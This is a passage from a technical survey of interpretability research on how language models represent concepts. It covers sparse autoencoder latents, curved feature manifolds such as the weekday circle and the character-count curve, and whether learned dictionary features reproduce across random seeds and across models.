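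Some concepts would still be divided among several latents under any training objective, as long as each latent reads along one direction and fires above a threshold. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. A single latent can separate that set from all other inputs only if a flat boundary can.

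Suppose the examples of one concept lie in the middle of a ring of other examples in a two-dimensional activation space. No straight line separates the middle from the ring, but three lines can form a triangle around the middle. If three latents each fire on the inner side of a different line, all three are active together only in the middle. Each latent also fires on part of the ring, so it looks mixed when examined alone. The concept requires several latents here because of how the network has arranged its activation vectors.

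The ring can't be picked out this way, because the region where several such latents all fire is always convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Any such region that covers the ring must also cover the middle. The same problem arises for "pets other than dogs" if the dogs lie among the other pets. Adding latents can make mixed ones selective in combination, but Zhang and colleagues point out that splitting can't solve every such case. Their results concern which boundaries are possible, and training may not find them. An SAE also has to cut one shape into pieces when a concept is curved, as with the days of the week.

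The "Einstein" latent is harder to classify. The meta-SAE shows that its direction shares components with other latents, which could reflect either how the network stores facts about people or how a sparse dictionary combines them. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could remove the "German" component while the model processes text about Einstein. If the model's answers about his nationality changed but its answers about physics did not, and removing the component had the same effect for other Germans, the network would be using the parts separately.

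## Concepts that take more than one dimension

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit on a single axis, however a dictionary divides them. If we place the days evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at 51.4, and project them onto the axis through Monday, each day's position is the cosine of its angle. The table gives these positions and those on an axis turned 10 degrees towards Tuesday.

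| Day | Axis through Monday | Axis turned 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.96 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Tuesday and Sunday land on the same point on the first axis, and two other pairs of days also coincide. The second axis separates all seven days, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No axis can keep every day next to both its neighbours, because the days at the ends of the line would each have only one.

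A single direction can still detect one day. A linear readout along Monday's direction with a threshold of 0.8 fires only on Monday, and seven such readouts could identify any day. The circle alone therefore does not show whether the network has one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features that share a plane.

### Features that can't be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers for every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift turns the list into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

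- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example, if knowing one is no help in guessing the other.
- The feature is a mixture. On some inputs b stays at zero while a varies, and these inputs don't overlap with the rest. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. Real activation vectors are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations,

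S = min I(a; b)

where mutual information measures how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Despite the name, a high value means that the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fit inside a thin, flat band:

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

Here f is the feature's list of numbers, v and c set the direction and position of the band, and ε (for example, 0.1) sets its relative width. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

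For seven equally frequent days placed exactly on a circle, S is 1.95 bits, because a day's position on Monday's axis narrows the choice to at most two days. M is 2/7, or 29%, because a straight line can pass through at most two of the seven points. If each day had its own axis, six of the seven would be at zero on Monday's axis, and M would be 86%. The scores can therefore distinguish a circle from a list of separate features.

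Both scores measure how the points are distributed but not what the network does with them, a limitation that Engels and colleagues acknowledge. The scores also depend on which texts are used to compute them. If the texts mentioned only towns around the shore of one lake, latitude and longitude would form a ring and count as irreducible, even though the network was the same.

### Finding circles in a dictionary

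An SAE can cover a circle with two latents, but both then have to be active at almost every point. Because latent activations can't be negative, the SAE also has to shift the circle with its constant vector. Engels and colleagues saw this when they trained an SAE with two latents on an artificial circle. When they used ten latents, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents were active at any point. If the circle contains only seven points, one for each day of the week, an SAE with seven latents needs only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours seven latents over two.

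Neighbouring latents on such a circle have similar directions, and the search relies on this. For one layer of the language model Mistral 7B, with a dictionary of 65,536 latents, it had four steps:

1. Link each latent to the two others with the highest decoder cosine, and delete links below 0.5.
2. Treat each connected group of latents as a cluster.
3. Rebuild the activation vectors from the cluster's latents alone, leaving out tokens on which none of them is active.
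4. Apply PCA to the result and look for a shape, or compute the two indices.

If seven latents were placed exactly at the days, neighbours would have a cosine of 0.62, which passes the threshold. Monday and Thursday would join the same cluster through the latents between them, despite having a cosine of −0.90. With five evenly spaced latents, neighbours would have a cosine of only 0.31, so each latent would end up in its own cluster. The method therefore works best when a dictionary covers the circle densely. In Mistral, a low threshold merged everything into one cluster and a high one isolated every latent, but the weekday cluster remained over a fairly wide range in between.

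The search produced about 2,700 clusters. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of them and found circles for days and months, with "winter" between December and January and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday. For GPT-2 small, they used spectral clustering to sort about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. They inspected about half and found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century.

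These circles usually appeared on the second and third PCA axes. The first axis tracked how strongly the latents fired, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

The indices narrowed the search, but people still had to inspect the clusters. When Engels and colleagues ranked the GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M), days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Combining the scores another way moved months to 105th. Many high-scoring clusters had no obvious meaning, and in Mistral only the days and months were both interpretable and clearly irreducible. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering misses them.

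### Arithmetic with days and months

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and equivalent prompts about months. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the valid options.

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
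| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 represents concepts such as the months in circles but can't do modular arithmetic with them. This is less surprising given that word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle.

For the two larger models, the researchers took the activation vectors at the day or month token and kept their five main axes of variation. They fitted a linear probe that maps these axes onto a circle. Then they moved a vector to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts.

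In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new day's answer led the old one by 2.58 points on average, or odds of about 13 to 1. With the plane found by clustering latents, the lead was 2.01 points, or about 7 to 1. When the researchers fitted both versions at layer 8 and applied them at layer 6, the clustered plane gave a lead of 2.32 points, while the ordinary probe had almost no effect.

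This is strong evidence that the models use the plane's information about the day. It doesn't rule out that they also use other information about the day, because the averaging removed any such information. Seven target points on a circle also don't show that the models treat the circle as a whole.

Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation vector to points all over the plane, inside and outside the circle. They concluded that the model uses the angle to determine the day. But seven separate linear readers, one for each day, would produce the same pattern if the strongest one determined the answer. At radius r and angle θ, the reader for a day at angle θᵢ outputs r cos(θ − θᵢ), which is largest for the nearest day at any radius. The experiment therefore can't distinguish one circular feature from seven linear ones.

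### Intensity and position

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two ideas in the linear representation hypothesis. One is that features are one-dimensional, and the other is that they behave linearly, meaning the network combines features by adding them and makes a feature more intense by scaling its vector. Olah considers linear behaviour much more important, and it allows for features with several dimensions.

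The assumption that scaling a vector changes only a feature's intensity also limits the shape of feature manifolds, because a change of meaning has to be a change of angle. Each point on a manifold lies on a ray from the origin, and the whole manifold shrinks to zero as the feature weakens. A faint mention of Tuesday would have a shorter vector than a strong one, at the same angle. The cone that Engels and colleagues found fits this description.

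Each ray has a fixed meaning, so it works like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. This explains why linear probes and steering vectors can succeed on a concept that forms a curve. Probing for or steering toward a value chosen in advance, such as Tuesday, requires only that value's direction.

### When distance has a meaning

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, by Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), gives conditions under which distance along a manifold matches distance between values. The paper defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For dates, the distance could be the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the year.

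They first assume that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously, so nearby dates have nearby directions. This determines the manifold's general form but not its exact shape. A circle of dates gives a closed loop, but the loop might be bent, or stretched in summer and compressed in winter.

Modell and colleagues also assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows. For small d, the cosine is about 1 − κd², where κ is the same everywhere on the manifold. The straight-line distance between the two unit vectors is therefore about √(2κ) × d. A path along the manifold consists of many such small steps, so its length is √(2κ) times the length of the corresponding path through the values. This is the theorem they prove.

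On the weekday circle, √(2κ) is 0.90 per day, and seven days add up to the circumference of 6.28. Monday and Thursday are 2.69 apart along the circle, but only 1.95 apart in a straight line. The theorem guarantees the distance along the circle. Its assumption covers only nearby values, so cosines between distant values can behave differently.

Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model and on years in GPT-2 small. They estimated distance along each manifold by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links.

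These distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For colors, the distances fit a circle of hues less closely. The years of the twentieth century appeared in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones, so the distances didn't match the number of years between them.

A logarithmic scale fitted much better. If each year's position is log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation is 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. However, Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithmic scale after the plain one failed on the same data, and other scales that stretch recent years might fit as well. The theorem can't be used to decide between scales, since it holds for any distance that meets the assumptions. The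 result would be more convincing if the same kind of scale, chosen in advance, also predicted the spacing in other models.

The estimates also depend on the method. The text embeddings matched simple distances only after PCA had reduced them to a few dimensions, although the discarded dimensions often contained clear structure. One false link between distant parts of a curve can create a shortcut that distorts many distances. In three dimensions, the day and month circles in Mistral bend up and down, so the flat circle is a simplification.

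### How latents cover a manifold

An SAE that reconstructs activation vectors well must preserve any curve they lie on, but the curve may be hard to find among the latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of covering a manifold. In subspace capture, a small fixed group of latents is active at every point, and their strengths give the position, like coordinates. In tiling, different latents respond to different regions.

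Tiling comes in two forms, shattering and dilution. In shattering, the latents active in one region of the manifold hardly overlap with those active in another. In dilution, the active groups overlap a lot, but no group with only as many latents as the manifold has dimensions can reconstruct the manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if a small group of latents spans the right subspace, the error is low, and all the latents in the dictionary point in sufficiently different directions. For a manifold in a plane, the cosine between any two latents has to be below 1/3. Seven latents, one for each day of the week, would break this condition because neighbours have a cosine of 0.62. The proof also assumes an ideal method of choosing latents, which a trained encoder may not match.

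In an artificial test with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, capture worked best with about four active latents per input. Fewer active latents led to shattering, and more led to dilution. The right sparsity therefore depends on the shapes in the data, and researchers don't know those shapes in advance for a language model.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, then levelled off. On average across the SAEs, the manifolds were diluted.

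Individual latents still had clear preferences, such as for particular days on the weekday manifold. When the concept was the year, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the decade and others that responded to years with the same last digit. The paper presents both kinds as localised detectors, but a last-digit latent fires at ten separate places along the century. A decade latent and a last-digit latent together identify a year much as two digits do, so this case looks more like composition than like latents that each cover one stretch of a curve.

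The joint reconstruction recovers the curve as a series of short, nearly straight pieces. A list of latents doesn't show which pieces belong together or in what order. To recover the groups, Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It records each latent as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fits

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and Jᵢⱼ is the remaining direct link between latents i and j. A positive J means that the two tend to fire together, and a negative J that they avoid each other. Captured manifolds should give mostly positive links, shattered ones negative links and diluted ones a mixture.

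The model can show that two latents fire together less often than chance even when their correlation is near zero. Suppose each latent fires on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens and they fire together on only one, where chance would produce ten. Their phi coefficient is −0.009. With only two latents, J is a quarter of the logarithm of (both × neither)/(first only × second only), which is −0.58 here.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising links and conditional co-activation separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and ordinary correlation did not. Engels and colleagues, however, did find the weekdays by cosine. The results may differ because their method needs a chain of neighbours, and three latents may leave gaps in it. Latents for Monday, Wednesday and Friday, for example, would have no positive cosines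 with one another on the ideal circle. The comparison shows that cosine is a poor guide for isolated pairs, but it didn't test chaining through a whole dictionary.

Latents that rarely fire on the same token don't necessarily share a manifold, since this is also true of latents for "Monday" and "banana". In a full dictionary, the Ising method still recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for degrees of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard such groupings as unreliable and call for dictionaries whose units are whole manifolds.

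### Counting characters

A study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the most detailed account of a network computing with a curve. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to work out whether the next word will fit. For example, if a 50-character line already has 42 characters, a word that needs ten more should go on the next line. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to estimate the character count.

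In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found ten latents that fire at different points in a line of text. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges are wider at larger character counts. Two or three latents are usually active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them.

The researchers also averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation among them. Reconstructions from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

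A linear probe along one axis could predict the character count with an R² of 0.985. This shows that position along the axis tracks the count well overall, but the model could still store the count along a curve that extends into several other dimensions, rather than along a line.

One reason for a curve is that an attention head compares two vectors with a dot product after a linear transformation. If the count i and the line width k each lay on a single axis, the result would be proportional to i × k. This product is 2,250 for 45 characters on a 50-character line and 5,000 for 50 characters on a 100-character line. Only the first line is nearly full, yet its product is smaller, so no single threshold would identify nearly full lines at every width.

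A rotation solves the problem on a circle. In a simplified example, each count i is at an angle of 2i degrees and each width k is at 2k degrees. Turning the widths back by 10 degrees makes the dot product cos(2(k − i) − 10), which is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something similar, twisting the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

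On a circle, however, the dot product falls slowly around its peak. In this example, it is still 0.985 when no characters remain. A curve that bends through more dimensions can make similarity fall faster with distance, so neighbouring counts are easier to tell apart. The model also uses several heads with different offsets. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the others help distinguish the two cases.

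Packing a sharply bent curve into six dimensions produces what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Cosine similarity falls as counts move apart, becomes negative, then rises above zero again. Two latents for distant counts can therefore have a higher cosine similarity than two for closer counts. Here cosine similarity reflects distance only locally, a possibility Modell and colleagues allow for.

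To decide whether the next word fits, the model represents the remaining space and the word's length in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse mainly where the correct next token was a line break. Within those six dimensions, replacing the vector for one count with the average vector for another was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

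*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes similar evidence from the training of a small transformer. Removing the counting subspace had no effect early in training, but it did more damage as the curve formed, at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

Open models have similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters per line and measured line-break accuracy and how well a linear probe could predict the character count.

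| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² for the count |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | Below 20% | 0.36 |

In the models other than GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for at least 94% of the variation among the average vectors, compared with 95% for six dimensions in Claude. Dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B also contained latents that fire most at particular positions.

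T-Tech didn't intervene on the curves, and their shape is weaker evidence than it may seem. As with the circle of months, PCA tends to produce waves and loops when similarity depends mainly on distance in a sequence. The fitted curves completed one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width of 150 that T-Tech had chosen. Repeating the analysis with several line widths would help show how much of this period comes from the data.

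### One curve or many directions

A defender of one-dimensional features can accept all of these results. Every point on a manifold is a direction, every latent that tiles it is linear, and the latents' strengths together specify the position. Olah's note similarly describes a linear manifold as a continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a small flat subspace. The two sides disagree about whether the individual directions are natural units.

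Olah suggests looking at intermediate values. If the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a continuous manifold over seven separate features. Engels and colleagues tried this with phrases such as "very late on Monday", using Mistral's activations near the end of the network. Phrases about late times shifted towards the next day, and those about early times shifted towards the previous day. This supports continuity, but separate features could produce the same result if Tuesday's feature were weakly active alongside Monday's. The plots also don't show whether the model uses these positions.

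Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activation vectors gradually from one value's average to another's and saw the output probabilities change smoothly. Any network whose output varies continuously with its activations should show some smoothness. A third value appearing along the way would be more informative. If the days of the week lay on an ideal circle, the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday would have the same angle as Tuesday. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the midpoint would have no component in Tuesday's direction.

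Researchers can also check whether different dictionaries learn the same directions. On a perfectly even circle, no starting point is better than any other, so each dictionary could place its latents differently. For character counts, Gurnee and colleagues found that latents in dictionaries of different sizes cover very similar ranges. They suggest that the start of the line is a natural anchor. This is some evidence that the ten latents are not just arbitrary divisions, although a few of them split further according to line width.

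The two descriptions also differ in how simply they explain the computation. The same head can find the end of a line at many widths because one twist moves the whole curve by a constant offset. A description in terms of latents has to list the link between each count latent and each width latent, and the constant offset appears only as a pattern in that list. Gurnee and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent apart from reconstruction error, and call the extra detail of the latents a "complexity tax".

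For character counting, the curve is the better explanation because it predicts what the heads do at widths between the latents' preferred values. The evidence for weekdays is less complete, since the arithmetic prompts have only seven possible answers. A better test would be to ask the model what day it will be in 18 hours and rotate the activation vector for Monday by half a day. If the rotation had the same effect as changing "early on Monday" to "late on Monday" in the prompt, the model would be using positions between the days as well as the days.

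## Whether the relations survive a change of dictionary

Most of the clusters and links between latents described so far were each found in a single dictionary. To check whether they come from the network, researchers can train another dictionary on the same network and look for them again. Patterns that disappear probably came from the first dictionary, while those that return are more likely to come from the network, although two dictionaries can share a bias.

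### Changing only the random seed

The smallest change is to the seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on one MLP of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights.

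Latents have no natural order, so a researcher comparing two dictionaries has to work out which ones correspond. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. For example, suppose one dictionary has latents A1 and A2, the other has B1 and B2, and their cosine similarities are as follows:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
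| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing A1 with B1, its nearest latent, leaves A2 with B2 and gives a total of 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

Paulo and Belrose matched the latents once by encoder vector and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

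These percentages depend heavily on how the SAEs are trained. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest strengths. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries without TopK, found that SAEs shared more than 90% of their latents.

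*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that stability across seeds depends on k, the number of active latents. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable when k was 64 and 56% when it was 128, but almost none were when it was 256.

The same paper predicted which latents would be stable from six statistics of a single training run, including how crowded a latent is by its neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the prediction identified the stable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often each latent fires. A latent's surroundings in one dictionary therefore help predict whether it will appear in another.

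A latent that doesn't recur in another dictionary can still be meaningful. One Pythia latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for identifying text that activates it. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. On average, though, latents that appeared in more dictionaries had better descriptions.

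### Different latents in the same region

When a latent does not recur in a new dictionary, that dictionary may have missed that part of the activation space, or it may cover it with different directions. Suppose one dictionary covers a plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The nearest latents have a cosine of only 0.5, so none would count as shared, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

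Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average share was about 75%. Many latents recurred in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia because it comes from a different network and smaller dictionaries, and they didn't require the encoder vectors to match.

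The unstable latents, which recurred in at most 5% of dictionaries, occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, which recurred in at least 95%. Their effective number of dimensions was 59–65% of the whole activation space, compared with 80–81% for the stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one dictionary also described the unstable latents in another well. A classifier trained on one dictionary to recognise unstable latents by their direction worked about as well on others. Individual unstable latents therefore differed between dictionaries but lay in largely the same part of the activation space.

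That shared region is large, however. It spans about 460 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or 60%, and a random subspace of that size would on average capture 60% of the variance in a set of directions. The result is good evidence that unstable latents occupy a similar region in each dictionary, but weaker evidence that they are alternative descriptions of a few small structures, like the two sets of latents in the plane.

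Unstable latents also matter less to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable latents from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents still had much less effect on both the reconstruction and next-word prediction. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more often about word fragments, with the word "substring" appearing in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

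Leaving out the unstable latents could therefore make the map more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from those most likely to recur. After a little more training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activation vectors almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

Two latents with matching directions may still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested this in the image model DINOv2 by comparing the effects of removing latents that matched across dictionaries. The share of pairs with sufficiently similar effects on the output rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs with a high cosine.

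### Moving mass between dictionaries

One-to-one matching doesn't suit feature splitting, because it can pair a broad latent with only one of the narrow latents that replace it. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, a mathematical method for rearranging one distribution into another with the least total movement.

They give each latent a mass proportional to its activation energy, E[hⱼ²], and scale the masses so that each dictionary's total is 1. Moving one unit of mass from latent j in one dictionary to latent k in the other costs

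cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ)

where ρⱼₖ is their co-activation. The cost is 0 if their strengths are always proportional and 2 if they never fire together. A transport plan specifies how much mass goes from each latent to each latent in the other dictionary, so that every latent sends and receives exactly its own mass. The cost of the best plan measures how much the two dictionaries differ.

In the earlier example, a broad latent splits into four equal narrow ones with the same direction, each with a co-activation of 0.5 with the original. The plan sends a quarter of the broad latent's mass to each narrow latent at a cost of 2(1 − 0.5) = 1 per unit, so the total cost is 1. This is half the maximum, even though the four latents together reconstruct exactly what the broad one did. A high cost therefore doesn't prove that information is missing. The plan is more informative than the cost because it shows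 the broad latent's mass dividing into four equal parts.

Absorption gives a different plan. In the earlier example, 10% of tokens start with S and 1% are "short". The table shows each latent's energy before scaling, assuming both features have a strength of 1.

| | S latent | "Short" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Absorption | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The optimal plan moves 0.09 from one S latent to the other and the remaining 0.01 to the absorbing "short" latent. That 0.01 is 10% of the original S latent's mass, exactly the share of its energy that the "short" latent absorbed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the plan recovers this share whenever the two features' strengths are proportional where they occur together. The proof covers only these four latents. In a full dictionary, other latents could also receive this mass.

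### Results from small models

The main experiment used TinyStories-1M, a small language model that writes children's stories. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each had 64 latents, with 16 active on each token. The average cost of moving mass between two of the dictionaries was 1.03 for stories about animals and 1.05 for stories about family.

Some of this cost comes from a penalty in the calculation that favours spreading mass over many latents. The penalty makes the best plan unique and easier to analyse statistically, but with it, even comparing a dictionary with itself cost about 0.38. Without the penalty, the costs for the two topics fell to 0.69 and 0.71, which correspond to an average co-activation of about 0.65.

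Latents matched across dictionaries much more often by when they fired than by their directions. Only about 1% had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, while about 30% had one with a co-activation of at least 0.7. Chance probably explains part of the gap, since a typical latent fired on a quarter of all tokens, which is enough to give unrelated latents a co-activation of up to 0.25. Still, the share of latents that recur depends on how researchers measure it.

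Whether the relations survive may also depend on the text. When Suvorikova and colleagues trained 20 SAEs, the difference between text about animals and text about families was small but appeared in all 190 pairs of SAEs. Changes in the latents' energies accounted for 64% of the difference, and changes in co-activation accounted for the rest. The difference did not hold up in three larger models, so it is not a general result about the two topics.

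Two latents from different dictionaries both responded most strongly to words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family stories, 98.75% of the smaller latent's mass went to the larger one, but this supplied only 54.76% of the larger one's mass. The larger latent covered nearly everything the smaller one did, along with a lot that came from other latents in the smaller one's dictionary. One-to-one matching would treat the two as the same latent, which is reasonable for the smaller one but hides much of what the larger one covers.

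The three larger models were GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted the latents by their energy on separate text and measured how much of the cost came from the groups with the highest and lowest energy.

| Group of latents | Share of energy | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | About 50% | 16–29% |
| Weakest | About 10% | 28–40% |

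The strongest group contained only 2 to 16 latents per dictionary, many of which fired on punctuation and common function words. A map usually shows every latent as one point, however much energy it has, so most of the points represent weaker latents. The weakest of these contribute to the disagreement far out of proportion to their energy.

Even the "larger" models have at most about 160 million parameters, so these results may not carry over to current language models. The penalty also blurs the Pythia results. When the researchers compared a dictionary with itself, only 28–29% of the mass stayed on the same latent.

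A researcher could use the transport plan to compare the links between latents as well as the latents themselves. If two latents share an edge in one dictionary's co-occurrence graph, the researcher could check whether the latents that receive their mass in the other dictionary also tend to share edges. This check could count an edge as preserved even if the latents at its ends had split.

### Comparing layouts across language models

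Two language models have different activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so the cosine between a latent in one and a latent in the other is meaningless. The relations among latents within each model can still be compared across models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) proposed that these relations might be similar even if the dictionaries contain different latents.

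They ran the same text through two models and paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no shared keyword among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs. Lan and colleagues compared the decoder directions of these latents in two ways:

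- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of variation in each layout and measures how well linear combinations of the directions in one match those in the other.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of latents in each model and measures how well the two lists agree.

SVCCA ignores some differences that affect which latents are close together. Suppose four latents form a rectangle 1 unit wide and 3 units high in one model, and their counterparts form a rectangle 3 units wide and 1 unit high in the other. Rescaling the axes turns one rectangle into the other, so SVCCA would give a perfect score of 1. But latents 1 unit apart in one model are 3 units apart in the other, and the rank correlation between the two models' distances is only 0.5.

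A comparison of middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B gave an SVCCA score of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was lower, at 0.195, but still far above its random baseline of about 0.0004. The two layouts therefore vary along related directions, but distances in one only weakly predict distances in the other. The low RSA score may understate how well close neighbours match, because most pairs of latents are unrelated and almost equally far apart, so the order of their distances is largely noise.

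Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents with related meanings. The table gives SVCCA scores for some of these groups, followed in brackets by the average for random pairings within the same group.

| Group | Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |

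All of these scores except the one for countries in Gemma were significantly above chance. This is better evidence of shared structure than a match between whole dictionaries, because it can't come just from separating broad topics such as emotions and countries.

The filtering keeps latents that fire on similar text in both models and excludes most others, so the result describes how the matching latents are arranged. It doesn't quite establish that layouts match even when the individual latents don't. The models in each comparison also shared a tokenizer and usually came from the same family.

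Changing the seed can lower these scores too. For two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with different seeds, SVCCA scores averaged 0.376 between matching layers, below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. Lan and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of these SAEs to training on only 100 million tokens. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two seeds gave a score of 0.94. A low score may therefore reflect poorly trained dictionaries rather than different networks.

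As a control, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-70m whose weights were random except in the embedding table. The resulting layouts had little in common with those from the trained model. This suggests that the similarity depends on what the networks learned, though that may be mostly the statistics of text.

### The geometry an autoencoder assumes

A pattern can also recur because every dictionary in the comparison has the same bias. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of SAE assumes a particular geometry of concepts and so tends to find concepts that fit it. The assumption comes from the rule that determines which latents are active.

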